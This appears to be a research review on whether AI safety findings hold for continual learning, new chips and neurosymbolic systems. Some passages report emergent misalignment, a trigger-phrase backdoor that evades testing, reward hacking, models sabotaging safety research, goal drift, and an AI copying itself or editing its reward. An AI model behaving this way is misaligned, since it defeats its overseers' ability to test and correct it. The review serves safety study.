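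Networks are often mistaken for robust when their gradients are just hard for an attacker to use. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences and found that seven relied on this effect. With better attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. They recommend simple checks. For example, an attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, and an attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't. A network trained with a new learning algorithm should pass both checks before anyone calls it robust.

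An experiment on image classifiers also gives a reason to expect adversarial examples under other learning algorithms. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered pictures slightly so that a network classified, for example, a dog as a cat, and then labelled the altered dog pictures as cats. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled pictures did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The alterations must therefore contain patterns that help to predict the category of ordinary pictures. Any method that rewards accuracy rewards the use of such patterns, although some methods might rely on them less.

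### Verdicts

The table assumes that the new method trains the network from scratch, with the same architecture and data. The verdicts on features are the least certain, because the best evidence comes from networks that each draw only one picture. A good test would repeat the comparison of Mamba and Pythia with two learning rules instead of two architectures. The baseline would again be a comparison between two networks of the same kind, in this case two trained with the same rule.

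| Finding | A rule that closely follows the gradient | Evolution strategy with a fixed reward | Open-ended search without a fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks contain readable features | Intact | To be re-measured | To be re-measured, and possibly easier to read |
| Adversarial examples exist | Intact | Intact | To be re-measured |
| Reward hacking | Intact | Tendency intact, frequency to be re-measured | To be re-measured, since people's choices can also reward appearances |

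## Learning that continues after release

Whichever learning algorithm a developer uses, it normally stops before release. If a user tells a chatbot that it did a good job, the praise doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. This is why tests before release are informative. We can write a model's output as

$$y = f(w, m, x)$$

where $w$ is the weights, $x$ is the current request and $m$ is whatever the model has kept from earlier work. When $w$ is frozen and $m$ starts empty, testers and users run the same function. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, puts it simply in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*: "If it worked yesterday, it should work today."

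A successor could keep learning after release and still use the transformer, human text, the same training objective and backpropagation. Companies have a strong commercial reason to try this. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel repeats a common remark that new employees take six months or more to become useful. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge, as it did with evolution strategies.

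### Where a model can store what it learns

The simplest place to store what a model learns after release is its context. The model attempts a task, sees the result, and reads a record of both before the next task. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the company's own test of whether systems improve with experience, a Claude model that learned only in context ranked first of 12 systems. Patel describes AI companies as betting on this approach. If a context window could hold six months of work, the weights might never need to change.

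A model can also store what it learns in a small part of the network that changes quickly. Google's *Titans* (2025) combines attention over recent text with a memory that is itself a small neural network. For each token, it works roughly as follows:

1. The model computes two vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$.
2. The memory, $M$, tries to predict the value from the key.
3. The gradient of its error measures how surprising the token was, and the memory's weights change in proportion:

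$$M_t = (1 - \alpha)\, M_{t-1} - \theta\, \nabla \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

4. Later, the model sends the memory a query and uses what comes back.

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the memory fades and $\theta$ is the step size. The full rule also carries over some surprise from earlier tokens. Suppose the memory is a single weight of 0.5, the key is 1 and $\theta$ is 0.1. A value of 2 produces a correction of 0.3, while a value of 0.6, which is close to the memory's prediction of 0.5, produces a correction of only 0.02. The rest of the network stays frozen. Titans could handle more than two million tokens, but Google released no code with the paper. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, reports that several unspecified design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

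Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues extend the idea in *Nested Learning* (2025). They point out that a transformer adapts at only two speeds, since attention responds to every token and the feedforward layers never change after training. Their model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks that update at different rates, so a slow block may still hold something that a fast one has lost. IBM reports that in Google's tests Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and several recurrent models. Goodhart says that Hope doesn't solve forgetting.

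The last option is to change the main weights. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a system called SEAL in which a model writes its own training data:

1. The model reads a new passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from it.
2. A training program fine-tunes the model on those statements.
3. The program asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage.
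4. In a preparatory stage of reinforcement learning, the program tries several self-edits per passage and trains the model to write more like the one that led to the best answers.

A Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. With self-edits it reached 39.7%. After the reinforcement learning it reached 47.0%, slightly more than it did with statements written by the much larger GPT-4.1. SEAL also solved visual puzzles in 72.5% of attempts, but the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right training settings.

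As the SEAL model learned one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. The reward counted only answers about the new passage, so it did not penalize damage to older knowledge or good behaviour. The model also has less control than "self-adapting" suggests. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), it chooses only data and training settings, and a fixed procedure makes the update.

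Google's "sleep" framework, from October 2026, moves information from fast memory into slower weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model periodically stops taking input, trains unused subnetworks to hold what it has recently learned, and clears its temporary memory. It then practises on examples it generates itself. It learned several unfamiliar languages one after another with almost no loss on the earlier ones, and absorbed facts better than a previous self-editing method. People still set the training rules. If Google used this in a product, the model's knowledge would change on a schedule that nobody outside the company could see.

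### Small updates with broad effects

A small update can change a model's character, and this could be harder to notice than forgetting, which shows up when the model fails old tests. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people, while the original model gave none. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

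*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts control experiments in which the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. So fine-tuning was not enough to cause the effect, even when the code was faulty. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to act like the sort of person who would secretly write insecure code, much as models that learned to cheat on coding tests also began to sabotage safety research.

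Later work made the effect easier to produce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice and similar data, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In a larger model, they produced it with the simplest possible adapter, which changes a table of weights by adding the product of two lists of numbers. SEAL uses the same general kind of adapter for its updates.

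The experimenters deliberately chose bad data, while a model that learned from ordinary work would see a mixture of good and bad. But some of that work could still teach bad behaviour. For instance, a sales assistant that learned from completed sales might learn to hide a product's faults because doing so helps make sales. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour, so a developer who noticed the problem could probably fix it.

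### How small risks add up

Suppose a model updates its main weights once a day, and each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing a serious fault. (These numbers are invented.) If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one fault within a year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^{365} \approx 0.84$$

If a model were updated daily and each update had a 0.5% chance of introducing a fault, the model would probably have a fault within five months. If a test before each update caught 90% of faults, the chance of one getting through in a year would be about 17%.

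Without such a test, the developer would need a daily risk of about 0.014% to bring the yearly risk below 5%. Showing that the risk is this low would take roughly 21,000 consecutive updates without a fault, or 58 years of daily updates. Goodhart also warns that a learning model could behave differently for different users. If 1,000 copies learned separately, the original daily risk of 0.5% would mean an average of five new faults a day.

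The calculation assumes that faults are independent and have a constant probability. But one bad source of data could cause many faults at once, or the risk could rise as the model diverges from the version its developers first tested.

### The dispute about goal drift

Byrnes thinks open-ended learning could change an AI's motives as well as add random faults. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he describes how people make progress by generating ideas, selecting those that work and building on them. He argued in 2025 that public AI models couldn't do this to any significant degree, because they could accumulate ideas only in a context window or during training. He expects brain-like AGI to do it by constantly changing its weights. As it discovered new options and new ways of thinking about the world, its motives could change, even if they were good to begin with. The system's own thinking would cause this,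 so its developers might see no change in its circumstances to warn them.

Continual learning also has a safety advantage, in his view. The reward corrects the system after each action, so a mistaken guess about what earns reward shouldn't last long. But the correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward. The system might also avoid the experience that would correct it, as a person might refuse an addictive drug for fear of getting hooked.

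Shah and colleagues defer most work on goal drift, partly because present architectures limit sequential reasoning. They also judged in April 2025 that models' reasoning during use was much too weak to transform their concepts. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a new rule from a few examples, and a 2020 forecast that AI would lag far behind people at learning to learn for a long time. They said developers should monitor this ability to notice when goal drift becomes more plausible.

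The evidence from ARC-AGI no longer supports that judgement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the model scored 97.5% on the original version. In ARC-AGI-3, a harder test, the player must work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves. When this test came out in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was about 0.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with a standard harness, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

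Other results are less impressive. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn from material absent from their training, such as invented game rules and fictional legal systems. The best model in its February paper, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. In July, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that twelve methods for improving this kind of learning gave only limited gains over putting all the material in the prompt. But GPT-5.1 is well behind the best current models, so its score is weak evidence of what Astra can do.

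None of these tests measures goals, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) examines them more directly by asking agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market. Recent models mostly kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted from the goal, they often followed it and failed to correct course. The effect depended heavily on the setting, and copying a predecessor's mistake is a much smaller change than rethinking one's concepts. Still, the result shows that context can redirect an agent while its weights stay frozen.

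DeepMind's condition for revisiting goal drift therefore seems to be met, although nobody has shown that current models undergo the deep change of concepts it had in mind. The two sides also disagree about which kind of learning matters. DeepMind's argument is mainly about learning in context, and it would offer little reassurance about a successor that learned in its main weights. Shah and colleagues also said that they did not expect an AI system to edit its own weights in the foreseeable future. SEAL, released two months later, was a limited step in that direction, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter *AI #193* that Astra can directly and usefully edit the weights of language models. If he is right, the expectation that AI systems won't soon edit their own weights is also a weak reason for deferring the problem.

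### What could replace a one-off test

If updates come in batches, a developer can test each one before releasing it. Datawizz (2026), a company that sells tools for specialised models, advertises such a system, which turns records of real use into training data, checks each update against current traffic, releases it in stages and monitors for drift. A developer could add safety tests, check the internal features that accompany bad behaviour, and keep the previous weights in case it needs to restore them.

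This doesn't work for a memory like the one in Titans, which changes with every token. Developers would have to test the learning process instead, by putting many copies through months of simulated work and measuring how each one behaves at the end. They could also wipe the memory regularly, so that no copy learned for longer than the tested copies had, but they would lose some of the benefit of continual learning.

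| Finding | Learning in context | Learning in a fast memory | Learning in the main weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release predict use | Intact for short contexts, to be re-measured for long ones | To be re-measured | Undercut |
| Helpful, human-like character | To be re-measured in long contexts | To be re-measured | To be re-measured after each update |
| Known features keep their meaning | Intact | Intact in frozen layers, to be re-measured in the memory | To be re-measured after each update |

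Even testing a model after every update could miss a fault that appears only in unusual conditions. In one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It then gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the phrase was present. Without the phrase, it did so less than 0.1% of the time, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have passed the model.

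Byrnes also warns that the testers may no longer understand the AI's work. Suppose an AI has spent six months planning a new company. Its decisions depend on everything it has learned, so a supervisor can't judge one in isolation, and checking 0.1% of them could take almost as much effort as redoing the project. A supervising AI could learn the same material, but then its own goals might drift too.

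Testing a model's current weights cannot show what it will learn later. Developers would have to rely more on limits outside the model, such as access controls and human approval for irreversible actions, and strengthen those limits as the model learned more.

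## Different hardware

New hardware can affect findings about AI in two ways. It changes which ideas are practical for researchers to try at scale, and therefore which successor they are likely to build. It can also change how an existing network behaves when engineers move it to a different chip.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Deep learning suits GPUs because it consists largely of matrix multiplication, which GPUs do efficiently.

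A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them, and fetching is slow. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use a standard formula for the speed a chip can reach:

$$\text{speed} = \min(P,\; B \times I)$$

Here $P$ is the chip's peak number of operations per second, $B$ is the number of bytes it can fetch per second, and $I$ is the number of operations it performs per byte. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion operations per second and can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it must perform about 295 operations per byte to run at full speed. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of 16-bit numbers involves about 1,365 operations per byte if the chip fetches each number only once. Multiplying one such table by a single list of numbers involves only about one operation per byte, so the chip runs at about 0.3%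 of its peak.

Two ideas that need the same amount of arithmetic can therefore differ in speed by a factor of hundreds. Researchers can test the faster one at a larger scale, and good results attract people who write software for it, which makes the next experiment easier. Software can greatly affect a chip's speed. AMD's MI300X has a higher advertised peak than the H100, at 1,307 trillion operations a second, but Patel and Singh report that it reached only about 620 trillion in independent tests and was slower than the H100. They blame its less mature software.

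Hooker's oldest example is the general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he couldn't make the parts precisely enough. When suitable electronics arrived during the Second World War, other people had to rediscover ideas such as the stored program.

Her main example is deep learning. By her account, researchers invented backpropagation in 1963, reinvented it in 1976 and 1988, and combined it with convolutional networks in 1989, but deep networks took about three decades to be widely accepted. The ordinary processors of the time carried out instructions largely one by one and spent much of their time waiting for memory. A few machines calculated in parallel, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, but their designers intended them for logic-based AI. In the 2000s, researchers began using GPUs, which engineers had developed for graphics.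 In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar change in machine translation. For more than a decade, the best systems relied on counts of short word sequences. Researchers had proposed a neural alternative in 1997, in which one part of a network reads a sentence and another writes the translation. The idea caught on only after researchers revived it in 2013, when GPUs were powerful enough. Google Translate switched to neural networks in 2016.

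All of these delayed ideas eventually succeeded. Good ideas that hardware is still holding back are much harder to identify. Hooker's candidate is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. Two researchers reported in 2019 that it ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done better on suitable chips, and Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to settle.

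### Hardware that follows the algorithm

Successful algorithms also shape hardware. Google designed the TPU for neural networks, and *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025) reports that it performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt as conventional chips when running them. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but more memory and faster access to it, which helps language models generate text. Saphra and colleagues encourage researchers to write algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, partly to create a market for those chips.

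This objection holds for established methods, and Hooker accepts that hardware is catching up with current research. But new methods benefit little from this. Hooker estimated that developing a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers want to see commercial demand first, and until they do, a new method has to work on chips designed for something else.

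The hardware lottery is therefore a reason to expect a successor that runs well on GPUs, at least at first. Mamba and the evolution strategy EGGROLL both run well on GPUs because their designers arranged the calculations to be done in parallel. The lottery also weakens the evidence against methods that have done badly on GPUs so far, including local learning rules.

Some companies are now committing to chips that run a much narrower range of programs than a GPU. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers. Yazdanbakhsh, of Google DeepMind, warns that chips favouring transformers could hold back alternatives such as text diffusion. Many diffusion language models are themselves transformers, so they might run on such a chip if it supports the way they use attention. Mamba, which is not a transformer, would be at a greater disadvantage.

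Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds a single model into each chip. Its HC1, announced in February 2026, has the 8 billion weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its circuits. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, a new model requires changes to only two of the chip's metal layers, and Taalas can turn a set of weights into working cards in two months. The company claims much higher speed and lower cost than Nvidia's B200, based on its own tests.

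A model on an HC1 can't learn in its main weights after release, so such learning can't make earlier tests outdated. But its developer can't correct a fault in those weights without making new chips. The model's behaviour can still change, because the HC1 also has ordinary memory that can hold small fine-tuning adapters. Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that even a very small adapter can make a model misaligned.

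### The same network on another chip

AI chips use much of their energy to move data. According to Patel and Singh, fetching 64 bits from separate memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a calculation takes a few. Intel's neuromorphic (brain-inspired) chip Loihi 2 avoids much of this energy use by keeping weights and activity beside each of its 120 cores.

In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted a language model with 370 million weights to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. Each entry in the model's main weight matrices is $-c$, 0 or $c$, so the chip can add and subtract inputs instead of multiplying them. The model has no attention and keeps a state of fixed size, as Mamba does.

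The model would generate an estimated 41.5 tokens a second on Loihi 2 and use 405 millijoules per token. Two transformers of roughly similar size generated 13 to 15 tokens a second on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices and used between 719 and about 1,200 millijoules per token. Loihi 2 would therefore be almost three times as fast and use about half the energy. However, the Loihi figures are preliminary, and the comparison is between different models as well as different chips. One of the transformers, from the Qwen family, was much more accurate, averaging 51.1% on six language tests compared with 39.6% for the model on Loihi 2.

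Abreu and colleagues also report that the same 370-million-weight model generated about 13 tokens a second on an H100 and used more than 20 times as much energy per token as on Loihi 2. But the H100 is a large data-centre chip that works best when it serves many users at once, and this test had only one user. The H100 was much faster than Loihi 2 at reading a 16,000-token prompt and used about a quarter of the energy.

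Accuracy matters more than speed for judging whether findings carry over. Loihi 2 uses fixed-point numbers, so Abreu and colleagues had to round the model's weights and activity, and they tested the effect on a GPU. With 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each activity, the average score went from 39.6% to 39.8%, and no single score changed by more than 0.7 points. With 8 bits for both, the average fell to 35.4%. Accuracy on a test of easy science questions fell much further, from 42.1% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Rounding too coarsely can therefore remove an ability even when the average score falls much less.

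If a developer moved a chatbot to a new digital chip as carefully as in the 16-bit version, findings about its behaviour should still hold. Its character, its tendency to hack rewards and the features in its layers all depend on its weights, and the new chip applies the same weights to the same inputs. Individual answers could differ, because a tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks when two have almost the same probability, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

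GPUs already have this problem, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions can vary. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. Such differences can change a particular answer but should hardly affect how often a model cheats or refuses. Engineers who need identical answers every time can keep the order constant.

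A chip may also reward changes to the network itself. Loihi 2 can skip any activity that is exactly zero, which GPUs do poorly. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, took the same 370-million-weight model and trained it further with a step that sets small activities to zero:

$$x_{\text{sparse}} = \text{sign}(x) \cdot \max(|x| - \Delta,\, 0)$$

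If $\Delta$ is 0.3, an activity of 0.2 becomes 0 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.5. The model learns a separate $\Delta$ for each table of weights. In the sparsest version, about 76% of the model's basic operations became unnecessary, and average accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.7%.

Richter and colleagues project that the sparse model on Loihi 2 would read a short prompt at up to 37 times the throughput of a transformer on the small Nvidia GPU. For generating text, their numbers imply an advantage of about 15 to 17 times. They calculated both figures from earlier measurements of the original model and didn't run the sparse one on Loihi 2.

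In *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), Xu, Qiu and colleagues converted much larger models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, to communicate by brief pulses called spikes. They round each activity to a whole number and send that many spikes. The receiving unit adds the weight $w$ once per spike, so three spikes contribute $w + w + w$, which equals $3w$. Sending the rounded number as spikes therefore adds no error, but rounding the activities does, as does rounding the weights to 4 bits. Average accuracy on six tests fell from 70.4% to 66.4% for the smaller model and from 73.2% to 70.5% for the larger one. Xu and colleagues estimated the energy savings without measuring them on a chip.

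Both conversions preserve most of the network's abilities but change it enough that developers would need to repeat their safety tests. Nobody has done either conversion on a frontier model, and Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic chips aren't yet ready for production use at that scale.

### Mortal computation

An analog chip represents numbers by physical quantities instead of digits. In a common design, each input is a voltage $V_i$ and each weight is a conductance $G_{ij}$, which determines how easily current flows. The currents add up on a shared wire:

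$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

Physical processes thus do the multiplication and addition where the chip stores the weights. However, no two analog components are exactly alike. Engineers can measure and correct many of the differences, but this takes effort, and some of the corrections drift over time.

In the 2022 paper that introduced the forward-forward algorithm, Hinton proposed accepting differences between individual devices. Manufacturers could make cheap, low-power devices whose connections and responses varied in unknown ways, and each device would learn weights suited to its own peculiarities. Those weights would be useless on any other device, so the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. He suggested it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

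Suppose a unit needs effective weights of 0.6 and −0.6, so that two equal inputs cancel out. The first device happens to multiply its two settings by 1.2 and 0.8, so training sets them to 0.5 and −0.75. With both inputs at 1, the output is 0. A second device multiplies its settings by 0.9 and 1.1. If someone copies the first device's settings to it, the effective weights become 0.45 and −0.825, and the same inputs give an output of −0.375.

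Such a device is also hard to train with backpropagation, which needs an accurate description of the forward calculation. Wright, Onodera and colleagues found a partial solution in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation* (2022). They sent signals forward through a real physical system and then passed the error back through an approximate digital model of it. They trained a vibrating plate, an electronic circuit and laser pulses in a crystal to do simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. The results were much worse when they trained entirely in the digital model and then transferred the settings to the real system. Local learning rules could avoid the need for a digital model, but they are also hard to scale.

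A developer can now test one copy of a chatbot and release a million identical ones. If mortal computers did reach the frontier, each device would have to learn separately, perhaps through distillation, which means imitating the outputs of an older device. The new device could give similar answers while working differently inside, so test results from one device might not apply to another. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of devices had a certain fault, testers would have to examine 59 devices chosen at random and find the fault in none of them.

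Researchers would also lose the full access they have on a digital chip, where they can read every weight and activation exactly. To work out what a mortal device calculates, they would need to know its peculiarities as well as its settings. They would also have to measure its activity with sensors, which would introduce some error. Probes might still work, but researchers would have to fit them to each device.

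Tests would also be harder to repeat. Electrical noise would make otherwise identical runs differ, so researchers who replace part of the device's activity to see its effect would have to average over many runs. Halving the remaining error would take four times as many runs. Components also change with temperature and age, so a result could go out of date even if the device had stopped learning.

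Mortal hardware would also reduce some risks. A mortal system couldn't copy itself to another computer, as Byrnes fears an AI might, and a thief couldn't steal it by copying a file. The system or the thief could still use distillation to train an imitation.

Exact copies have advantages that frontier developers are unlikely to give up. In large training runs, thousands of chips hold the same weights, process different text, and average their gradients. Mortal devices couldn't do this, because a change that improves one device might harm another. Hinton himself argued in 2023 that sharing knowledge this way may make digital intelligence superior to biological intelligence. Mortal computation seems more plausible for small devices that have to run on very little power.

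| Finding | Careful digital port | Sparse or coarsely rounded version | Mortal device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour measured on the original network | Intact | To be re-measured | To be re-measured on each device |
| Known features and circuits | Intact | To be re-measured | To be re-measured on each device, where sensors allow |
| A test of one copy covers every copy | Intact | Intact | Undercut |
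| Researchers can repeat a test exactly | Intact | Intact | Undercut |

### Rules and forecasts that count operations

Governments use training computation as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. The developer of such a model has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks.

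Training an ordinary transformer takes about six operations per weight per token. Patel and Singh use this rule to estimate that Llama 3, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the EU's threshold. A model with about 111 billion weights, trained on the same text, would cross it.

On different hardware, this count could stop indicating how capable a model is. The Act defines a floating-point operation as one that involves floating-point numbers, which computers store as a whole number scaled by an exponent. Loihi 2 uses fixed-point arithmetic, so on a literal reading, training on a chip like it might not count. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, avoids this problem by also counting integer operations toward its threshold of $10^{26}$.

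An analog chip performs neither kind of operation. A regulator could count the operations a digital computer would need to do the same work, but the count would depend on how closely the computer had to imitate the chip. Multiplying a 4,096 by 4,096 table by a list of inputs takes about 34 million operations. Simulating the electrical behaviour of every component that stores the table could take many times more.

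Forecasts that use scaling curves have a similar problem. If developers run the same training method on a more efficient digital chip, the curve relating error to operations stays the same, but they can run more operations on the same budget. A forecaster then has to update the cost of an operation and the dates that depend on it. On an analog chip, the number of operations no longer has a clear meaning. The forecaster would need another measure, such as energy or the number of training examples, and enough results on the new hardware to fit a new curve.

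The EU's rule partly allows for such changes. The European Commission can adjust the threshold as hardware improves, and it can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results and how many people use it.

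## Programs and symbols in place of learned weights

Most of a neural network's learned information is in its weights, which nobody can read directly. A successor could store its information in programs or explicit rules instead. Many people expect such a system to be much easier to understand. That would require it to be legible, meaning that a person who reads its internals can correctly predict what it will do.

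Program synthesis is the automatic search for such programs. Chaudhuri (2025) explains in *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* that the goal is still to learn functions from data, but the functions are programs found by a mixture of symbolic search and gradient descent. Designs differ mainly in how much they leave to a neural network.

### From a solver to a growing library

The smallest change is to let a network pass part of a problem to a solver, a conventional program that applies fixed rules. *Solving Olympiad Geometry without Human Demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, in which a language model generates extra points to add to a diagram and a deduction engine derives what follows from them. Together they solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. Readers can check the proof line by line, although it doesn't show why the model generated a particular point.

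A network can also write whole programs, which a checker then runs and scores. Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve work this way, and so did some early attempts at the ARC puzzles. In 2024 Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, selected those that reproduced the examples, and solved 50% of a public test set. Claude Opus 5 later solved nearly all of the original puzzles without such explicit code. François Chollet, who devised ARC, would probably still call this program search. He described OpenAI's o3 as searching over "programs" in natural language, with the chain of thought as the program, in December 2024 comments quoted on Simon Willison's blog.

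*DreamCoder* (Ellis et al., 2021) builds a library of reusable code as it solves tasks. It looks for pieces of code that its solutions share and stores the useful ones as new commands, so that later solutions can be shorter. When it learned to sort lists, it used a command it had built for finding the nth largest number. The sorting program would contain 32 function calls if written in the original commands, and the researchers estimated that a brute-force search for it would take more than $10^{72}$ years.

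Chollet wants to make program search the main way of learning. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes a design in which a network suggests promising candidates, a symbolic search assembles them into a program, and the system saves useful new abstractions in a library for later tasks. His laboratory, Ndea, originally aimed to merge deep learning with program synthesis, but in an April post it presented its method, "Symbolic Descent", as an alternative to deep learning itself. One difficulty for any such method is that a small change to a program usually breaks it, while a small change to a weight usually makes a network only slightly better or worse.

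### FunSearch step by step

*Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. The problem concerns a grid in which every point has $n$ coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap round at the edges. A cap set is a collection of points with no three on a line. The largest cap set in two dimensions has four of the nine points. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and nobody knows the size of its largest cap set.

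1. A person writes a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The person leaves the function that sets the priorities almost empty.
2. A language model receives some of the best priority functions so far and writes a new one.
3. The checker runs the new function, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise scores it by the size of the cap set it produces.
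4. High-scoring functions go into a database, and the process returns to step 2.

After many rounds, FunSearch found a short function that builds a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. The function runs without the language model. When the researchers read the code for a related problem, they noticed that it treated certain coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry and improved their result again.

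### The case for legibility

That episode is good evidence for legibility, because people learned something from the code and used it successfully. DeepMind had more practical reasons to prefer AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs to Google's data-centre computers over a neural network, partly that engineers could read the rule, debug it and predict what it would do. Engineers can also deliberately edit one part of a program, whereas changing one weight in a network tends to affect many things at once.

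Explicit rules also make it easier to prove how a program will behave. Suppose a program lets water into a tank only when the level is below 90 centimetres, and never adds more than 5 centimetres at a time. Then it can't raise the level to 95. This proof covers every starting level below 90, while a test covers only the levels somebody tried. In *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, Dina (2026) reports on a London start-up whose AI tool searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules.

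Dalrymple and colleagues propose a much more ambitious version in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes how the AI's environment behaves and how the AI affects it, and a safety specification states what the AI must or must not bring about. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Leading companies had done little of this work. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found that only 2 of 80 safety papers from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 were about "safety by design", the category that includes formal proofs.

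The framework doesn't require that people can understand the AI. A verifier could certify a program that nobody understands, and someone could understand a program without any proof about it. The claim that a program is understandable therefore has to be tested separately from the claim that it has been verified.

### Symbols that don't mean what their names say

In many neurosymbolic systems, a network converts a picture into symbols such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and explicit rules turn the symbols into a decision. Developers usually train the network only on whether the decision is right, because labelling every symbol in every picture is expensive. The network can then make correct decisions even if its symbols don't have their intended meanings. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

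Suppose a system looks at two switches and has to say whether exactly one is up. This is the exclusive-or rule, $a \oplus b$, where 1 means up and 0 means down. If the network reads every "up" as "down" and every "down" as "up", all the answers are still correct, because

$$a \oplus b = (1 - a) \oplus (1 - b)$$

More data doesn't help, since the reversed reading gives the right answer for all four combinations.

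Marconato and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They used three bits and asked whether the number of 1s was odd, so flipping any two bits leaves the answer unchanged. To count the possible shortcuts, let $g$ be the true bits, $\alpha(g)$ the network's reading of them and $\beta$ the rule. A reading fits all the labels if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g$$

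$g$ has eight possible values, and four readings give the right answer for each. That makes $4^8 = 65{,}536$ ways to answer perfectly, only one of which has the intended meaning. In the experiment, every model that learned the task almost perfectly had found a shortcut, whichever of three neurosymbolic methods it used. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, between 82.9% and 100% of the almost perfect models had found a shortcut, even though the training data included every combination of digits.

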